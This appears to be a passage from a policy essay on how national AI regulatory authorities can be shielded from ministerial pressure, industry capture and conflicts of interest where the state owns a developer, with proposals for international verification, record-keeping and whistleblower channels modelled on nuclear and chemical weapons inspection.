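A separate agency is ideal, but a small country may have to place its fifteen specialists in its technology ministry. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades oversight bodies on five levels. The second-highest requires "significant operational independence" and defined powers such as investigation and fines. This level is a reasonable minimum for a state that only hosts data centres. A state with leading developers should meet the highest level, which adds statutory guarantees and the power to make rules.

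The four tests that exposed the weakness of Japan's old nuclear regulator apply here too. An AI authority inside a ministry also needs some safeguards of its own:

- The minister may set general policy in writing, but may not give instructions about a particular company, site or model.
- The authority has a legal right to examine models and sites, and does not depend on a company's goodwill for access.
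- Nobody who works on a case holds shares or share options in an AI developer or chip company.
- Staff do not move to or from the ministry's AI promotion unit within two years.
- If a minister overrules the authority, the minister must give written reasons, and the international agency receives a copy within a day.

The safeguards are estimates, but they address real problems. BIS controls exports and also has the task of "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" (Senate Banking Committee letter, 2026). An official who delays a large sale for security reasons is therefore working against part of the bureau's mission.

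*DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a former director of Britain's AI Security Institute has been interim head of AI at the institute's parent department since August 2025. Such moves are normal in a civil service, but if the institute gained the power to stop a training run, the possibility of a later job in the department would give its director a reason to avoid displeasing it.

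Pressure can also come from ministers who have promised results. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, argues that an evaluator needs independence from vendors, police forces and the parts of government that have "staked political capital" on AI's success. A technology minister who has announced a new data centre has much the same stake.

### When the state owns or funds the developer

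A government that owns shares in a developer, or is its main customer, loses money or capability when the authority stops a training run. In that case, the authority should be outside any ministry that holds the shares or manages the contracts, and parliament or a judicial body should have to approve the appointment and dismissal of its head. The government should also publish its stake and the value of its contracts, or disclose them in confidence to the international agency where secrecy is essential.

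Even a well-protected official may give way to an order from the top of the government, so some safeguards should not depend on officials resisting pressure. Companies could send each declaration to the national authority and the international agency at the same time. If the contents were too sensitive to share, the agency could instead receive a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The agency could not read the declaration from this code, but it could later tell whether someone had changed it.

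A state-owned developer should also receive more international inspections than a private one of the same size, even though its government may object that this is unfair. A state-owned company's violation may be the government's own policy, which a national authority is much less able to check than a violation that a private company hides from the government.

### Small states, captured officials and dishonest governments

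One post, divided between people who already work for the state, is enough for most of the many governments that will object that they cannot staff such an authority. Staffing is harder for a poor country that suddenly attracts several data centres, but it could charge their owners a fee. The £1.5 million pay bill, divided among twelve sites, comes to about £125,000 each, a small sum for a large data centre.

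Even a well-funded authority can lack experienced inspectors. Eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors had less than a year's experience, even though the United States has 55 operating plants for them to inspect. Inspectors in a country with one or two data centres would get very little practice. They should join inspections abroad, and the international agency should lead the first visits in their own country. If a government still cannot find anyone to register a site and enter it, it should delay the site's opening.

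A second objection is that the industry will capture the authority. The industry has more money and more experts, and many of the authority's specialists will have worked in the industry or hope to. The risk is lowest for counting tasks, since two inspectors who count the same chips should get the same number. It is much higher when officials must judge whether a model is safe, because a sympathetic official can nearly always find a reason to approve it.

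For that work, the authority should rotate the staff assigned to each developer every few years, publish how many applications it refuses and have a second team review a sample of its approvals. Operators' fees should go to the treasury, so that the authority does not lose income when it closes a site. These measures would hinder regulatory capture and make it easier to notice, but they cannot rule it out in a field with few employers.

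A government can order its authority to hide violations, and no domestic law can fully prevent this. The international agency therefore has to make its own measurements, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. It can also compare the national register with chip makers' sales records and look for undeclared data centres in satellite images. A single government would find these sources hard to control.

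Syria's chemical weapons programme shows how much a government can hide and why records still matter. OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 places may have been involved, and that its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025. In January 2026 the National Authority, now under a new government, handed over 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages.

Those papers arrived far too late to prevent chemical attacks, but they may help inspectors find what remains. An AI treaty should therefore require companies and the authority to keep their records for many years, and make it a crime to destroy them. It should also give officials a confidential way to contact the international agency directly. A government that wants to hide a training run would then need the operator, the authority, customs and the electricity company to stay silent, and any one of their employees could report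 it.
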